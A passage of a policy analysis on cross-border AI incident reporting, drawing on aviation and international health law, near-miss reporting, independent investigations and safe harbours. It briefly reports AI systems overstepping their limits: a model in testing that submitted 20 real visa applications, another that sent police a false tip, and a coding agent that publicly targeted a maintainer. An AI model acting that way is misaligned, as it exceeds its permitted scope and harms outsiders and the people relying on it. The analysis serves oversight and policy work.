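| Escalate (5) | State-sponsored hacking with an AI coding tool; mass production of sexual deepfakes; psychological harm to chatbot users; a Russian influence campaign; websites that fed propaganda into AI training data |
| Alert (2) | An exposed database on a platform for AI agents; a coding agent that publicly targeted a software maintainer |
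| Discard (3) | An alleged ricin plot; military targeting systems; a developer's alleged failure to warn police about a user |

The criteria worked best for sudden, severe incidents in which AI's role was clear. They worked less well for the deepfakes and the psychological harm, where no single image or conversation was severe enough to escalate. Gomez and colleagues report that both cases escalated once they grouped the individual events. But they also report that neither case reached "severe" in any one category on the scale's numerical descriptions, so the result seems to have depended partly on judgement.

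The third discarded case is the most troubling for a system that crosses borders. It closely resembles a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in which an 18-year-old killed eight people. OpenAI faces 38 lawsuits in the United States for allegedly failing to warn police about the shooter's use of ChatGPT, according to CIVICUS LENS's *AI GOVERNANCE* (2026). The framework discards such a case because the AI might have helped detect the danger but did not cause the harm. That makes sense for a list of AI incidents, but police in one country may still need a warning that only a company in another can give.

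### Why the study expects under-detection

Gomez and colleagues compared the design of existing rules, including the EU AI Act and California's SB 53, with what the ten cases required. They traced the missed incidents to four features of those rules.

Most reporting duties apply only after harm has happened. A developer may see someone steal a model's weights, or see the model help with a weapon, but not see whether harm follows. International health law avoids this problem for diseases such as smallpox, where even a single case must be reported. The EU's Code of Practice partly avoids it for stolen weights, but only for its signatories.

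The rules also assess incidents one at a time. At its peak, the image generator Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour, and a reviewer who scored each image separately could have missed the scale of the harm. DORA, by contrast, makes financial companies combine incidents that share a root cause.

Some thresholds are hard to apply. A developer cannot easily tell from its own data whether someone's health has suffered "serious harm" or whether a product has infringed fundamental rights. SB 53's thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion are clear but exclude much damage. DORA's thresholds, such as 100,000 affected clients or an outage of more than 24 hours, fall in between.

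Finally, the rules are written for events with a beginning and an end. OpenAI estimated that about 500,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Treating this as an incident would create a duty to report that never ends, but otherwise authorities may never hear of it. The researchers suggest monitoring such harms as banks monitor fraud, and reporting any unusual rise. This would first require common definitions and continuous data from several developers. It also risks treating the existing level of harm as normal.

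The study does not show how many incidents current laws miss. It uses ten cases chosen to cover different risks and tests its own criteria on them, and other assessors might have classified some differently. Its finding about who holds the information is more persuasive. Developers can usually see a hazard first and have the least incentive to report it, while the people who could judge the harm often cannot see what caused it.

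### Plans for a cross-border system

The Future Society, a civil society organisation, proposed international infrastructure for AI incidents in May 2026. The proposal has six pillars, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *The Case for Cross-Border AI Incident Infrastructure*, and would divide the work among governments, multilateral bodies and frontier AI companies. In its wider programme, The Future Society advocates common reporting frameworks, secure information sharing, early warning and coordinated responses. In the hospital case, early warning might mean telling Kenya about the omitted head injury before anyone had proved the cause. A coordinated response might mean withdrawing the software in every country on the same day.

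Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international reporting pilot on 28 October 2026 at a leaders' meeting hosted by Norway and Finland, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). The pilot would be voluntary, cover near misses, and begin with shared categories and secure reporting. Expert talks are to follow but have no timetable, according to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026). Two weeks earlier, at a closed meeting in Singapore, governments had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to report AI-enabled cyberattacks faster, according to Ng (2026), in *Singapore International Cyber Week*.

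The UK Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November 2026, in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, that Britain would seek a "Manchester Compact" at the G20, over which it presides in 2027. The compact would cover the disclosure of risks and incidents, among other aims. The G20 includes Germany, India and the United States, so the compact could reach every country in the hospital case. However, G20 agreements are usually political promises, and companies would not have to report until national law required it.

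Cost is an obstacle to all these proposals. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that coordination gets too little investment because whoever invests in it bears the cost while everyone shares the benefits. He suggests that organisations exchange their plans in advance, including how they would act on a warning. For example, India and Germany could agree now on who would call whom after a death.

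Governments may also do better to extend existing bodies. Chatham House (2026) concludes from past disasters that governance after a crisis works best when it uses existing institutions and monitoring. It also suggests that the UN's digital technology office could write protocols for cross-border AI incidents without waiting for a treaty.

### What aviation's rules would add

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, gives each state connected with an aircraft accident a defined role. The state where the accident occurred must notify the others promptly and open an investigation, which it may delegate. Each of the others may send a representative with access to the evidence, and must supply relevant information when the investigators ask.

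| State in Annex 13 | Reason for its role | Nearest match in the hospital case |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | The accident happened there | Germany |
| Registry | The aircraft is on its register | None |
| Operator | The airline is based there | Germany, for the hospital |
| Design | It has jurisdiction over the designer | India for the software, the United States for the model |
| Manufacture | It has jurisdiction over the company that assembled the aircraft | India |

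The duty to notify the state of design would be the most useful part to copy. Germany would have to tell India and the United States about the death, and Indian and American authorities could contact the two companies even if the hospital's message had been lost. American investigators could also help secure the version of the model in use that day, which a German authority may have no power to demand from a company in California.

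Aviation investigations under Annex 13 aim only to prevent accidents, not to assign blame, and they also cover serious near misses. The AI Act could separate prevention from blame in major investigations, instead of using one report for both.

Other features of the aviation system would transfer poorly to AI. A crash is obvious and has a location, while a death caused by a wrong ranking may look ordinary on a busy ward. A developer can also replace a model overnight, whereas wreckage stays as it is unless someone moves it. Aviation has experienced investigators and only a few large manufacturers, but thousands of companies may adapt one AI model. States could not investigate every AI error this way, so they would have to reserve the system for deaths and large-scale harm.

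### What international health law would add

The International Health Regulations require states to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of assessing that an event may be a public health emergency of international concern. States must report an event that meets at least two of four criteria: it has a serious impact, it is unusual or unexpected, it could spread internationally, or it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade.

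A short test like this would suit AI because officials could apply it before anyone knew the cause of an incident. The duty to report an outbreak also applies whether it is natural or deliberate. Under a similar duty for AI, officials would not need to decide whether a model malfunctioned or someone misused it. Each state has a contact point that the WHO can reach at all times. The WHO can also ask a state to verify news from unofficial sources, so it can take up an outbreak that the government has not reported.

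However, the 24 hours start only after the assessment, so a slow assessment delays the notice. Health authorities can find a virus in their own laboratories, but much of the evidence about an AI model is on its developer's servers. A state would therefore need to require companies to report incidents to it before it could report much to other states, and the study of twenty jurisdictions found no such requirement for AI providers in force outside the EU. AI also has no equivalent of the WHO. Countries have hesitated to report outbreaks for fear of travel bans, and a government might likewise hesitate to report a fault that could close foreign markets to one of its largest companies.

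### One lead reporter, or one message to everyone

Legislators could simplify the hospital case by making one company report for the whole chain. The Indian company would be the natural choice, because it deals with both the hospital and the Californian company. NHTSA already accepts one report per crash in most cases. The main objection is that the authorities would have no second account if the reporting company stayed silent or misunderstood the fault. That company would also have to describe a model it cannot inspect.

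A lead reporter makes more sense when one company must file several reports on the same facts, such as when the Californian company sells its own software and has to report to the AI Office twice. When several companies must report, the lead company could write a shared account of events and the others could add what only they know.

A second option is to send the first notice to everyone at once. Article 26(5) requires the hospital to inform the provider first, and only then the importer or distributor and the authorities. One message to all of them would prevent a distributor's help desk from delaying the report. US hospitals already report deaths involving medical devices to both the manufacturer and the FDA.

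The objection is that authorities would receive accusations before anyone with technical knowledge had checked them, and a hospital might blame software for its own staff's mistake. For deaths, this seems acceptable, since an authority can wait a day for the provider's explanation before acting. The provider would still have to forward the message to the developer, because the hospital may not know whose model the software uses.

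### Near misses and incidents during testing

In September 2026 GovAI made seven recommendations for reporting regimes, including mandatory reports of near misses. The argument for these reports is that a close call can reveal a fault before it kills anyone. The main objection is the number of reports this could require. The definition that Wei and Heim use might cover every ranking that a nurse corrects on a busy ward, and staff might stop recording corrections if they had to fill in a form for each one.

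One compromise is to make reporting near misses voluntary. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* lists mandatory reports for severe incidents and voluntary channels for near misses among the ideas with notable support at a meeting of 36 experts in London in December 2025. But companies could then withhold the most embarrassing near misses. It might work better to require reports of near misses only when they reveal a fault that other systems are likely to share, as in the eighth criterion of Gomez and colleagues.

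GovAI's proposal would also cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Two cases from Anthropic support including them. Hoefer describes a model that was supposed to fill in a practice form but found the real one on a US State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. Another model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. Developers could object that such a duty would expose confidential research and flood authorities with reports of failed experiments. Limiting the duty to tests that affect outsiders, or nearly do, would address much of that objection.

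The Frontier Model Forum (2026) warns against merging mandatory incident reporting with the continuous exchange of safety information, which depends on trust between the participants. Companies may share less with one another if regulators could use every message as evidence. This is a good reason to keep the channels separate, but it does not justify leaving serious incidents to voluntary exchange.

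### Independent investigations

GovAI recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would also require AI providers to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, and would give the agency power to obtain the information it needs to investigate.

The main difficulty is getting access to evidence across borders. A German investigator could question the hospital's staff but would need American help to enter a data centre in California. An American agency would likewise need German help to question the staff. Governments would need an agreement like Annex 13 that let investigators from each country see the others' evidence, with rules to protect trade secrets and patients' records. Few public bodies currently have the expertise to examine a frontier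 model, so investigators might have to start with a few cases a year.

GovAI also wants developers to plan fixes for the failures that investigators find, with checks that the plans are carried out and a duty to share lessons across the industry. Sharing too early could help attackers exploit a weakness, so authorities might have to warn affected companies privately before publishing.

### Safe harbours

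A safe harbour protects a company from some legal consequences of reporting. GovAI proposes piloting one for early and candid reports, and IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests shielding developers from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. Companies want this protection because, as Hoefer points out, plaintiffs and prosecutors can use a candid report against them.

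The patient's family could fairly object that a company should not escape responsibility by confessing promptly. Legislators can reduce this problem by protecting the report but not the facts in it. A court could then refuse to admit the Indian company's report as evidence but still question its engineers and order it to produce its logs. The protection should also exclude companies that deliberately mislead the authority.

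National borders limit this protection. Germany could promise not to use the Indian company's report in its own courts, but the promise would not bind a court in Texas if an American patient died from the same fault. If German authorities shared the report with the FDA, the company might face a lawsuit in the United States that it had avoided in Germany. Countries that want to exchange candid reports would therefore have to agree on how their courts may use them.
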